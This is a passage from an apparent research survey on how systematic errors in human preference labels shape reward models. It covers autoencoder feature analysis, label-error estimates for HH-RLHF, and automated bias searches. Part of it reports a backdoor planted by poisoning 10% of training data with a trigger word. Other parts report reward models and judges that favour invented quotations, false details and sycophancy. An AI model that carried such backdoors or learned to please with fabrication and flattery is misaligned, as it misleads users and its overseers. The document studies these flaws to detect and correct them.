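$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}.$$

The constant $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all features, and it prevents rare features from getting extreme scores. If $C$ is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4. A feature with totals of 1 and 0 scores about 0.01, but would score 1 without the constant.

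Shi and colleagues ranked the features by the absolute value of $s_i$ and had GPT-4o rate the top ones from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety. They kept 32 features with a rating of 5. To check GPT-4o's ratings, they had people rate 500 randomly chosen features. The human and GPT-4o ratings were identical for over 80% of these and never differed by more than two points.

Agreement that a feature is relevant does not guarantee that anyone has understood it. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, but its score of 0.59 means it was more active in chosen responses than in rejected ones. Perhaps it responds to refusals, which often mention the thing they refuse. GPT-4o and a human both described another feature in terms of avoiding harm, but it was more active in rejected responses, so the method counted it as unsafe.

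Finally, Shi and colleagues scored the pairs. For each response, they added up the strengths of the safe features, subtracted those of the unsafe ones, and divided by the number of tokens. A pair's score is the chosen response's result minus the rejected one's. They removed between 2% and 10% of the pairs, starting with the lowest scores, and trained new reward models on the rest. For comparison, they also removed pairs at random or in order of reward difference, smallest first, which amounts to ranking by loss. The table gives accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench, and the averages are over five removal rates.

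| Pairs removed | 1B model, 4% removed | 1B model, average | 3B model, 4% removed | 3B model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 92.3% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Random | 93.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| By reward difference | 92.8% | 92.6% | 94.5% | 94.7% |
| By safety features | 94.2% | 93.5% | 96.5% | 95.8% |

Removing 4% gave the best results for the safety features, so the averages are a fairer comparison. On average, the safety features beat reward differences by about one percentage point. This gain is small, given that accuracy after random removal varied by 1.75 points across the five rates in the smaller model, but the safety features did better than reward differences at every rate in both models. Shi and colleagues also removed pairs according to ratings from GPT-4o-mini, without an autoencoder. The smaller model then averaged 92.2%, so having a language model judge the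 pairs directly did not produce the same benefit.

A test in which they deliberately reversed labels gives stronger evidence that the features are connected to particular labels. When they reversed the labels of the 0.5% of pairs with the highest safety scores, about 500 pairs, the smaller model's accuracy on safety fell from 92.3% to 83.1%. It fell only to 89.9% when they chose the pairs by reward difference. When they reversed 5% of labels, accuracy on general chat was still 91.3% with pairs chosen by safety features, but fell to 57.5% with pairs chosen by reward difference. The features had picked out labels from which the model learned mainly about safety.

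### Low scores are not always errors

It is less clear that the pairs with low scores are mislabelled. In one published example, a user asks how to exploit someone else's personal information without being caught, and the chosen response explains how. This pair scores −2.28, and its label looks wrong. In another, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story. The chosen response gives writing advice, while the rejected one refuses to help with poisoning. This pair scores −1.39, although its label looks right. A third pair scores −1.30, even though the chosen response declines to write a story that links offensive traits to a French accent and the rejected one writes it.

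A deeper problem is that the method takes the sign of each feature from the labels. In the geographer's dataset, 88% of labels favour the confident answer and 66% favour the correct one. Suppose an autoencoder finds one feature for confidence and another for correctness, equally strong when active. By the formula above, the confidence feature would score about 2.4 times as high as the correctness feature. If the method scored pairs by the confidence feature, the labels that favour hedged answers would score lowest, and removing them would do the same damage as confident learning.

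However, the developer would have a ranked list of features with confidence near the top, which ranking labels by loss doesn't provide. A reader may realise that confidence is a poor reason to prefer an answer about geography, and can then suppress the feature or look for the labels that produced it. (Researchers have also made such lists before training a reward model, by applying autoencoders to the preference dataset itself.) SAFER would leave confidence off the list, because it uses GPT-4o to discard features unrelated to safety. That filter helps keep irrelevant patterns out of a safety score, but an unexpected bias is likely to look irrelevant too.

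*SteerRM* generates versions of the same response in different formats, finds the features that change with the format, and suppresses them whenever the reward model scores a response. This requires no retraining, but it leaves the labels unchanged, so the next reward model trained on them could learn the same preference for formatting.

### A mistake with a known source

In most reward models, nobody knows which labels caused a given fault, but *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines four models, including one where the cause is known. In an earlier experiment, researchers had tampered with 10% of that model's training examples so that a trigger word in the prompt would reverse its preferences. On Anthropic-HH, adding the word reversed 92.5% of the preferences that the model had got right without it.

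The study also altered responses in two ways that didn't require tampering with training data. First, GPT-4o reworded influential parts of both responses, without changing their meaning, until the reward model's preference reversed. Second, the experimenters added a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one, such as a sentence calling it helpful and safe. In a leading open reward model, the rewording reversed 41% of correct preferences on Anthropic-HH, and the added sentences reversed 36%.

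The experimenters then trained classifiers to tell altered pairs from unaltered ones, using either the reward model's raw activations or an autoencoder's features. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy for the model with the trigger word. Guessing would be about 50% accurate.

| Alteration | Raw activations, linear probe | Raw activations, small network | Autoencoder features, small network |
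|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 49.2% | 51.4% | 92.7% |
| Added sentences | 81.0% | 73.6% | 98.2% |
| Trigger word | 53.3% | 54.3% | 92.7% |

The gap is surprising because an autoencoder computes its features from the activations and cannot add information to them. Part of the explanation may be that the experimenters averaged over all the tokens in each response to get a single list of numbers. If the activations along some direction are +1 at one token and −1 at another, they cancel to zero. The autoencoder in this study sets negative strengths to zero before the averaging, so the corresponding feature averages 0.5. A fairer test would apply a similar threshold to the raw activations at each token. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the learned features and how much from the threshold.

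The classifiers also learned partly to recognise how the experimenters had made the alterations. For the leading open model, accuracy on reworded pairs fell from 94.6% to 72.5% when Claude did the rewording instead of GPT-4o. With new warnings and endorsements, accuracy fell from 93.9% to 83.1%. Both lower accuracies were still well above those for raw activations.

Suppressing features tests more directly whether they cause the reversals. The experimenters picked the 200 features that an alteration had strengthened most, suppressed them, and counted how many reversed preferences became correct again. They repeated this with 200 random features.

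| Alteration | Selected features suppressed | Random features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| Added sentences | 50.4% | 27.0% |
| Trigger word | 95.1% | 14.1% |

The mistake caused by tampered data was concentrated in a small set of features, and suppressing them removed it almost entirely. For mistakes caused by rewording, suppressing the selected features worked no better than suppressing random ones, presumably because rewording affects many features. A shared preference for a confident tone may be more like the trigger word in the tampered data, since Fein and colleagues could represent hedging with a single direction. But the study of triggers and rewording altered the inputs of finished models and did not examine raters' mistakes, which are usually less consistent than a trigger.

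### When a simple probe does as well

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) is the most direct challenge to autoencoders. It compared probes trained on autoencoder features with ordinary probes trained on raw activations. Across 113 datasets, the autoencoder probes did worse on average than logistic regression, a standard simple classifier. This held in each difficult condition where the researchers had expected autoencoders to help, including when the training labels were noisy. The researchers also found that ordinary methods could provide many of the same insights into what a model had learned.

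This result conflicts with the large advantage for autoencoders in the preference-instability study, and the broader test deserves more weight on whether autoencoders improve detection in general. A developer who already suspects a preference for confidence should probably start with a simple probe, as Fein and colleagues did. The main reason to use an autoencoder is to discover biases that nobody suspects. It can do that by bringing confidence to someone's attention, even if another method measures confidence more accurately.

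### Recovering the feedback from a language model

Developers who use DPO have no separate reward model to examine. Marks and colleagues tested whether the original feedback could be recovered from the language model itself. In one experiment, they trained three small models to write positive film reviews, using a reward based on a public list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4. Because they knew the reward for every word, they could check how accurately they had recovered it.

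They trained autoencoders on the five layers that had changed most during training, then fitted a probe to the autoencoders' output to estimate the reward for each word. For one of the models, the probe's estimate was 2.0 for "loved" (true value 2.9) but −0.81 for "precious" (true value 2.7). Across the three models, the probe got the sign right for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones. It was much worse at ranking the words: the estimated and true rankings had an agreement of only 0.02 to 0.09, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

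Probes of models trained with DPO to be either helpful and harmless or toxic were at least 99.8% accurate when the task was only to separate good feedback from bad. A language model can probably distinguish toxic text from polite text without any feedback training, so this high accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems.

An error in the recovered reward for "precious" could mean that the language model never learned the word's true value, or that it did and the probe failed to recover it. Marks and colleagues found that the probe was more accurate for words that the model generated often, which suggests that the model had learned too little about the rarer ones. They also used GPT-4 to identify features that seemed relevant to writing positive reviews, then switched those features off. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, and did not change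 in the third. These features therefore accounted for only a small part of the models' performance.

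## Which systematic errors have been found in real preference data?

Researchers can also run an autoencoder on the preference data without examining a reward model. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) did this with seven public datasets and listed what the raters in each one favoured and disliked. They used learned representations of the responses from a general-purpose model that had no access to the labels. The lists therefore describe patterns in the labels but don't show how much of each pattern a reward model would learn.

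### From pairs of responses to named preferences

An embedding model first turns each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. Movva and colleagues subtract one response's numbers from the other's, which removes most of what the two have in common. In the Vanuatu pair, both answers name a town in Vanuatu, so the difference would mainly reflect the tone and the choice of town. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It has only 32 features because adding more mostly produced duplicates, and about four are active for any one pair. A feature is positive if the first response has more of the property and negative if the second does.

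To name a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs of responses in which the feature is strong and describes how the responses in each pair differ. A smaller version of GPT-5 then reads 300 other pairs and marks which response in each fits the description better. Movva and colleagues discard the feature unless these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values.

The last step is a regression of the raters' choices on each feature:

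$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell),$$

where $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$ and $\ell$ is how many more words response $A$ has than response $B$. Including $\ell$ keeps a feature from getting credit merely because the responses that have it are longer. Movva and colleagues convert $\beta_j$ into a change in win rate, which compares how often a response wins when it has more of the feature than its rival and when it has less. If the two would otherwise have even chances, a change of −31 points means that the response with the feature wins 34.5% of the time and its rival 65.5%.

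### What raters favoured and disliked

The table shows selected results. Arena comes from LMArena, a website where visitors ask questions and compare two chatbots' answers. HH-RLHF is another name for Anthropic-HH. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment held conversations about values. In the Reddit data, preferences are inferred from votes on comments.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
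|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Complies with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 22% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose, not lists | −48 | 16% |
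| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 | 12% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |

Movva and colleagues read the Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests. Users overwhelmingly chose the other response, which was often unsafe. Users also voted against responses that avoided sexual content, by 14 points. That effect did not change when the researchers dropped every pair containing an explicit refusal, so a general dislike of refusals does not fully explain it.

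The result for uncertainty in HH-RLHF is the closest match to the Vanuatu example. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a change of −14 points corresponds to a lead of about 0.28 points for the more direct response, far less than the 1.5 points assumed for a confident tone in that example. But 0.28 is an average over all kinds of prompts, including those where the raters could judge the content themselves.

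It is also unclear how many of these choices were mistakes. The feature covers both hedged answers and responses that give no answer, and a rater who prefers a useful answer to a deflection has not made a mistake. Movva and colleagues also removed the questions they could identify as having objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, where a preference for confident wrong answers would be easiest to see. Their finding fits the mild bias against hedging that Zhou and colleagues measured, but we cannot tell from it how often the bias led raters to choose a wrong answer. Both findings point to the danger that a reward model may learn to avoid all uncertainty when the raters only wanted an answer where one was possible.

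Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so the features do not correspond exactly across datasets. To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues wrote a common list of 12 features and had a language model mark which response in a pair showed more of each feature, for 10,000 pairs per dataset. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Arena users strongly preferred an informal tone, the feature PRISM participants disliked most. Reddit users favoured a critical stance that emphasised harms, but raters in Community Alignment did not.

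Developers often train on several such datasets at once. Opposite preferences may then cancel out, or the larger dataset's preference may prevail without anyone having chosen it. Neither outcome would show in a reward model's overall accuracy.

A dataset can reveal a preference for a feature only if the responses in a pair differ in that feature. For example, if both responses in every pair were equally confident, no analysis of the labels could detect a preference for confidence. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instructions but saw different kinds of responses. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with diverse values, so its responses differed more in content.

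### Reversing a thousand Arena labels

Because each feature has a value for every pair, a developer can trace a suspicious pattern to the labels behind it. Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and reversed their labels, so that the refusal was marked as preferred. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench on which guessing scores 25%. Accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and scores on other subjects changed by no more than the margin of error.

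The model's starting score was 8.9%. A model that had learned nothing about safety would have scored about 25%, so the original labels had taught this one to prefer unsafe answers.

Some of the improvement may, however, come from a shortcut in the test. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a method for finding such shortcuts in text data, examined the same safety questions. In every pair where one answer contained an apologetic refusal, that answer was the preferred one, and the wording multiplied the odds of being preferred by 161. Reversing labels in favour of refusals would push a reward model towards favouring apologies, which could raise its score on this test without making it any better at recognising harm.

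Whether the original labels were mistakes depends partly on policy. In one of the pairs with the strongest refusal feature, a user asked for a fictional interview with the sole survivor of a plane crash that heavily hinted she had eaten the others. One model wrote it, and the other declined because of the "implied harmful acts". The user chose the story and presumably meant to. A developer may have good reasons to want the refusal, but reversing this label replaces the user's preference with the developer's.

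Arena's votes also produce a public ranking of chatbots, and the same reversal moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 rating points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A bias in the votes can therefore affect which models rank highest as well as how developers train them.

### When the pattern is real but the labels are right

Raters in Community Alignment voted against responses that emphasised sustainability, by 34 points. A developer who saw only this result might conclude that the raters didn't care about the environment and reverse the labels, as Movva and colleagues did for refusals.

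The response pairs suggest instead that raters disliked the mentions of sustainability because they had little to do with the request. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommended renting or buying second-hand. A beginner asked how to build a website, and the rejected response began with the environmental impact of web hosting. Sustainability probably appeared so often because the model had been told to give answers with diverse values. Movva and colleagues add that 75% of the raters described their politics as centrist or left-leaning, which makes hostility to environmentalism an unlikely main cause. It may still have contributed, since the strength of the dislike varied significantly with the raters' politics and country.

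If irrelevance is the main reason, most of these labels are correct, and reversing them would teach a reward model to reward digressions. But a reward model trained on the unchanged dataset may learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even in answers to someone who wants to cut their household's emissions. Adding pairs in which sustainability is relevant would address this, because penalising every mention would no longer fit the labels.

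The regression cannot distinguish these cases because it gives each feature one coefficient for all prompts. Movva and colleagues also caution that the coefficients are correlations. The regression controls only for length, so if direct answers also tend to be more detailed, a preference for detail will look partly like a preference for directness. A reward model can learn either pattern regardless of which one influenced the raters, but a developer who wants to correct the labels needs to know which one did.

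### What the lists leave out

Movva and colleagues measured how much of the raters' behaviour the features explain by using them to predict choices and comparing the result with a reward model trained on the same data. Across five datasets, the features achieved on average 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The figure was 93% for Arena, where a few simple rules predict many of the choices, but only 30% for HH-RLHF.

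Most of what a reward model can learn from HH-RLHF is therefore missing from its list. Some of this information is lost before the autoencoder, since a simple classifier using the full embeddings achieved only about half of the reward model's improvement. One likely reason is that a reward model uses the prompt as well as the response, so it can learn that raters want caution on one kind of question and directness on another. A bias that appears only on questions the raters can't answer would also depend on the prompt.

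The features on these lists seem meaningful. Some raters in Community Alignment had explained their choices in writing, and the method did not use these explanations. In 60% of 5,000 cases, the explanation matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four random inactive ones. The method also did better than Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier approach that asks a language model to read the pairs and propose principles behind the choices. Of 50 features from each method, 43 from the autoencoders significantly predicted raters' choices, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI. The earlier approach also missed the Arena users' preference for unsafe responses.

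### How many of the labels are wrong?

Several groups have estimated the error rate in HH-RLHF. Their figures range from 13% to 39%, largely because the groups counted different things.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports the highest figure. Cleanlab, a program based on confident learning, flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples from HH-RLHF, or 39%. The dataset has 160,800 training pairs, exactly half the number of samples, so each sample is apparently a single response that counts as good if the rater chose it and bad if the rater rejected it.

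This set-up would flag many responses even if raters always chose the better response in each pair, because a good response gets a bad label whenever it is compared with a better one. With such raters, a model that could predict exactly how each response ranks among all the others would still flag 11% of responses under the threshold rule of confident learning. These would be strong responses that lost to stronger ones and weak responses that beat weaker ones. A less capable model would flag more. If its estimates of a response's chance of winning were accurate on average but spread evenly between only 37% and 63%, it would flag 39%.

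The same paper's figures for other datasets fit this explanation:

| Dataset | What the label records | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm in one response | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness of one response | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Overall score of one response | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Which of two responses a rater chose | 39.0% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Which of two Reddit comments won more votes | 47.8% |

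The flagged share is much higher for labels that record a comparison than for labels that describe one response. Comparisons might also be noisier, but they are unlikely to be ten times as noisy. The 39% is better read as the share of responses whose label a model could not predict than as the share of labels that are wrong.

*RLTHF* (2025), a study of how to reduce human labelling, kept the pairs together. It trained a reward model on all the labels, then counted a label as wrong if the model scored the rejected response higher. By this measure, 25% of the labels were wrong. This method avoids the problem with single responses but still mixes errors with close calls. If three-quarters of raters truly prefer one response, a perfect model will disagree with a quarter of their labels. Like other comparisons of labels with a model's predictions, the method also misses errors that the model shares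 with the labels.

An outside judge depends less on the labels. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare pairs from HH-RLHF with similar pairs that seemed to contradict them, and decide whether either label was wrong. It found fault with 14.9% of randomly chosen training pairs and 18.4% of randomly chosen test pairs. The result depends on the judge, though. When Song and colleagues gave the test pairs to models from three companies, all three agreed on only 48%, mainly because some were stricter than others about calling a label wrong.

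Song and colleagues also looked for pairs that were more likely to be wrong than a random one. They measured how much a small language model's prediction of a label changed after it read a similar labelled pair, and flagged the pairs with unusually large changes in either direction. Gemini faulted 32.4% of the flagged pairs, over twice the rate for random pairs. Like other methods that compare labels across similar pairs, this one would miss a mistake that raters made on all of them.

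Their training experiment suggests that the errors they found were mostly scattered. After they trained a language model on all the data with DPO, it agreed with the recorded label on 71% of clean pairs but only 41% of the confirmed errors. For most of the errors, the model had learned the opposite of the wrong label from the rest of the data. Random errors should behave this way, and the result is consistent with the small benefit of repairing them, which raised overall accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points.

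Human checks have not settled the matter. In the test by Min and colleagues, judges rejected 13 labels in one random sample of 100 and 33 in another, with ties allowed. *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), a study of how models handle questions with no correct option, reports that over 40% of the chosen answers in a sample of 50 questions were factually wrong. This is a different kind of error from a wrong label, because a rater who must choose between two wrong answers can label the pair correctly and still give a model a wrong answer to imitate.

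*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows why people who reread the response pairs in HH-RLHF can disagree about the error rate. Some labels are plainly wrong. In one pair, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities. The chosen response talked only about board games, while the rejected one suggested dancing, hiking and cooking. In other pairs, both responses give harmful advice or false information, and neither label is right because the raters had no option to mark both as bad.

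Yeh and colleagues also examined the pairs on which their own annotators disagreed. They attributed 37% of the disagreement to different thresholds for the same criterion, 29% to different criteria and 28% to subjective questions, which leaves about 6% for all other causes, including clear mistakes. Anyone estimating the error rate must therefore decide how to treat pairs that have no correct label, and published estimates treat them differently.

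### Labels from people without a settled preference

There may also be no correct label because the rater had no preference before being asked. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) bases this argument on decades of survey research. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Later work found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices.

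Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' responses, and in PluriHarms they rated how harmful a prompt was. The researchers searched for cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical items, and counted the ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. This happened in 20% of the cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

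In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, response and model were identical. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, meaning the person had no real opinion to report. They attributed another 14 to preferences constructed on the spot. In one of these, a person gave ratings of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. They attributed four cases to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view. These proportions depend on the researchers' reading of each case and describe only ratings already found to be inconsistent.

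Ratings also varied with a prompt's wording. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness, but rated an equivalent request in different words 0. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Three pairs are too few to establish how common such differences are in general.

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that the inconsistencies skew ratings in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters rated harm 13 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be mechanical, since a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The stricter raters' consistency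 also doesn't prove that they were right.

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the objection, among others, that the raters were simply careless. They reply that inconsistencies also occur among people who pass attention checks, and vary with the wording and type of content. In a case like the greeting, a developer should ignore the rating whether the rater was careless or had no opinion. The distinction matters more for the question about the role model, where greater care would not remove the ambiguity.

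Another objection is that a richer statistical model, with separate parameters for each rater and item, could account for these patterns. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist but argue that the cases need different treatment. A rating that reflects no opinion should be dropped, while one that depends on the question's wording may still be informative if the wording stays fixed. To tell them apart, a developer needs the same person's answers to repeated or reworded questions. Most preference datasets lack these, but a small number of repeats would be cheap to collect.

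The strongest objection is that the effect on trained models may be small. Both datasets contain ratings, and raters may find it easier to choose the better of two concrete responses than to place one response on a scale. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that many comparisons probably reflect stable preferences, and that nobody has yet tested whether filtering raters by consistency improves a reward model. They also concede that someone who picks a response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that is reasonable to train on.

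Asking raters the same question again would do little to reveal a bias they share. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly reliable, even if the developer meant something else. A rater who always picks the confident answer will look just as reliable. If that answer wrongly gives Luganville as the capital of Vanuatu, the rater will choose it every time.

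## Can a reward model's biases be found by testing it from outside?

If a rater habitually picks the confident answer, a reward model trained on that rater's choices should score confident answers higher. Anyone who can run the reward model can test for this, without access to the labels or the activations, by changing one thing about a response, such as its tone, and measuring how much the score changes. Fein and colleagues tested for a bias involving hedging this way because they already suspected it. Researchers now look for biases that nobody suspects by having language models suggest what to change.

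### An automated search

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a search that starts from 20 topics, such as Python debugging and conspiracy theories. A language model writes questions that users might ask on each topic, six open models answer them, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model then reads several answers to the same question and proposes attributes that set the high-scoring ones apart. The researchers reverse the scores given to this model, so that the answers the reward model scored highest appear to be the worst, which steers the proposals towards faults.

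To test an attribute, a language model rewrites answers to include it while changing as little else as possible. The strength of the reward model's bias towards attribute $A$ is the average change in score:

$$R(A) = \text{average of } \big[r(x, y_{\text{with }A}) - r(x, y_{\text{without }A})\big].$$

A judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the same pairs of answers. $J(A)$ is the share of pairs in which it prefers the version with the attribute, counting a tie as half. The attribute is a bias if $R(A)$ is above zero and $J(A)$ is below one half, meaning that the reward model favors the attribute and the judge disfavors it.

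The search keeps the attributes that come closest to this combination, uses a language model to generate four variations on each, and tests again. After five rounds it has tried about 320 attributes per topic. Three rewriting models from different companies then repeat the test on new questions, because a single rewriter might change something else along with the attribute. For one candidate, long paragraphs in lists of TikTok ideas, the bonus was 6.37 points with one rewriter and 0.27 with another.

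### What it found in a leading reward model

Wang and colleagues ran the search on Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that led RewardBench 2 at the time. Seven of the 20 topics produced a total of 17 candidates. On a final set of unseen questions, ten of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows five of the ten, with ranges across the three rewriters.

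| Attribute added to the answer | Topic | Change in score | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% |
| Unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | Made-up events | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8% to 18% |
| Claim to learn continuously from conversations | The model's consciousness | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11% to 12% |
| Assurance that vigilance is responsible scepticism | Conspiracy theories | +0.24 to +1.05 | 9% to 36% |
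| Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17% to 26% |

The quotations are invented. In one example, a user asked whether a newspaper had corrected a poll, and the original answer said only that it could not provide such information. The rewritten answer added that the paper's editor, "Jane Doe", had called the story false. Because of this result, the researchers tested a broader attribute that they had written themselves: specific but false details about an event that never happened. Such details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred them only 15.6% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 2.52 points corresponds to a 93% chance that a rater would choose the answer with the false details.

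The search found the bias toward triple spaces by accident. One of the sampled answers contained a typing error, so the language model proposed typing errors as an attribute, then repeated words, then extra spaces. The reward model gave lower scores for the first two and higher scores for the third. None of the original answers that were checked contained triple spaces, so a method that only compared existing answers could not have found this bias.

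The size of a bias depends heavily on the topic. Triple spaces raised the scores of answers about conspiracy theories by 2.37 points and lowered the scores of workplace emails by 3.68. The average effect over all 20 topics was only +0.07, so a test on a general mixture of questions would probably have missed the bias. List formatting similarly added 2.30 points to how-to guides but almost nothing to answers in general.

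The search has to test hundreds of attributes for each topic. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model to explain in one step why a reward model prefers one response to another. They tested each explanation by adding the attribute it named to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one, then used DPO to favour explanations that passed both tests. For one reward model, this raised the share of explanations that passed both from 32% to 48%.

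From 50 response pairs, the method identified six possible biases in another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, including preferences for wording more assertive than the content justified and for precise-sounding estimates of uncertainty. The researchers then added such features to rejected responses and trained the reward model to keep ranking them below the chosen ones. The model's accuracy on a test of resistance to superficial features rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on knowing the biases.

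### Planting biases to see whether the search finds them

Wang and colleagues planted three biases in a reward model's scores to check what their search might miss. The biases favored section headings, lists, and cheerful openings such as "Sure". When a response had the attribute being tested, they added a fixed bonus to its reward score and subtracted the same amount from the score that stood in for the judge's opinion. They also added random noise to both scores. The test covered only the first step of the search, in which a language model proposes attributes.

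That step could still propose the planted attribute when the noise was much larger than the bonus, which suggests that the proposals do not depend entirely on the scores. Cheerful openings and lists are well-known habits of chatbots, and a language model might suggest them whatever the scores were. Finding them is therefore weak evidence that the search would find a bias nobody has described before.

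The step worked best when some of the sampled answers had the attribute and others did not. The test was small, with ten trials in each condition. Wang and colleagues conclude that they have probably not missed any obvious and pervasive bias in Skywork-V2-8B, but have probably missed others. They report that their initial attempts to find biases with sparse autoencoders were less successful.

### What the judge adds and what it can miss

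A list of everything a reward model rewards would include both faults and merits, and correct answers would be among the merits. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, separates the two using knowledge that did not come from the raters. For example, it can very probably identify Port Vila as the capital of Vanuatu, so it would flag a reward model's preference for a confident answer that names Luganville.

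However, the search can reveal only disagreements between the reward model and the judge. If both favor the same fault, $J(A)$ is above one half and the search discards it. The search could easily discard sycophancy this way. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compared people with three language-model judges on pairs of responses that differed mainly in how much they agreed with the user. People chose the more sycophantic response about half the time, while the judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

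Giving a judge written principles does not necessarily correct its biases. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the preferences of Gemma, a Google model that was judging texts by Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted reward for sycophancy was positive. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which tests judges for 12 biases, found that Skywork-V2-8B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were both highly susceptible to several of them. Judges may have picked up the same errors as the raters, because they also learn from human text and often from human feedback.

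Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little, because people would also find the reported biases undesirable. That is a reasonable argument for the biases they found, but their judge would have missed any bias it shared with the reward model. It did judge at least some flattery undesirable, such as telling believers in conspiracy theories that their vigilance was responsible scepticism.

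The judge can also flag something harmless. In one example, a user who believed that aircraft trails were a plot received a bare refusal, and the rewritten version added advice to see a mental health professional if the subject was distressing. Some readers would find this advice considerate and others patronising, so calling it a bias means accepting the judge's position on a matter of taste.

Another weakness is that the judge compares answers one pair at a time. Ending an answer with "Hope this helps!" added about 0.9 points to the score, and the judge was exactly indifferent to the phrase, so it did not count as a bias. The phrase is harmless once, but a language model trained on this reward might learn to end every answer with it. A judge that sees only two answers to one question cannot notice the repetition.

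A second judge helps only if it suits the task. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) had one model check another's reasoning before giving a final verdict. Models that resisted a bias in their own judgements were not reliably good at catching it in others'. Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model on several biases, did poorly at checking one Qwen model's biased reasoning.

### Scoring every one-word answer

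Researchers can also test every answer of a certain kind, which requires no proposals or judges. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models based on Meta's Llama and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

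Two reward models from the same developer gave their highest scores to different values, one to "love" and the other to "freedom". The lowest scores went to slurs, words for violence and fragments of computer code, but also to neutral names for groups of people. The model that favoured "freedom" gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score.

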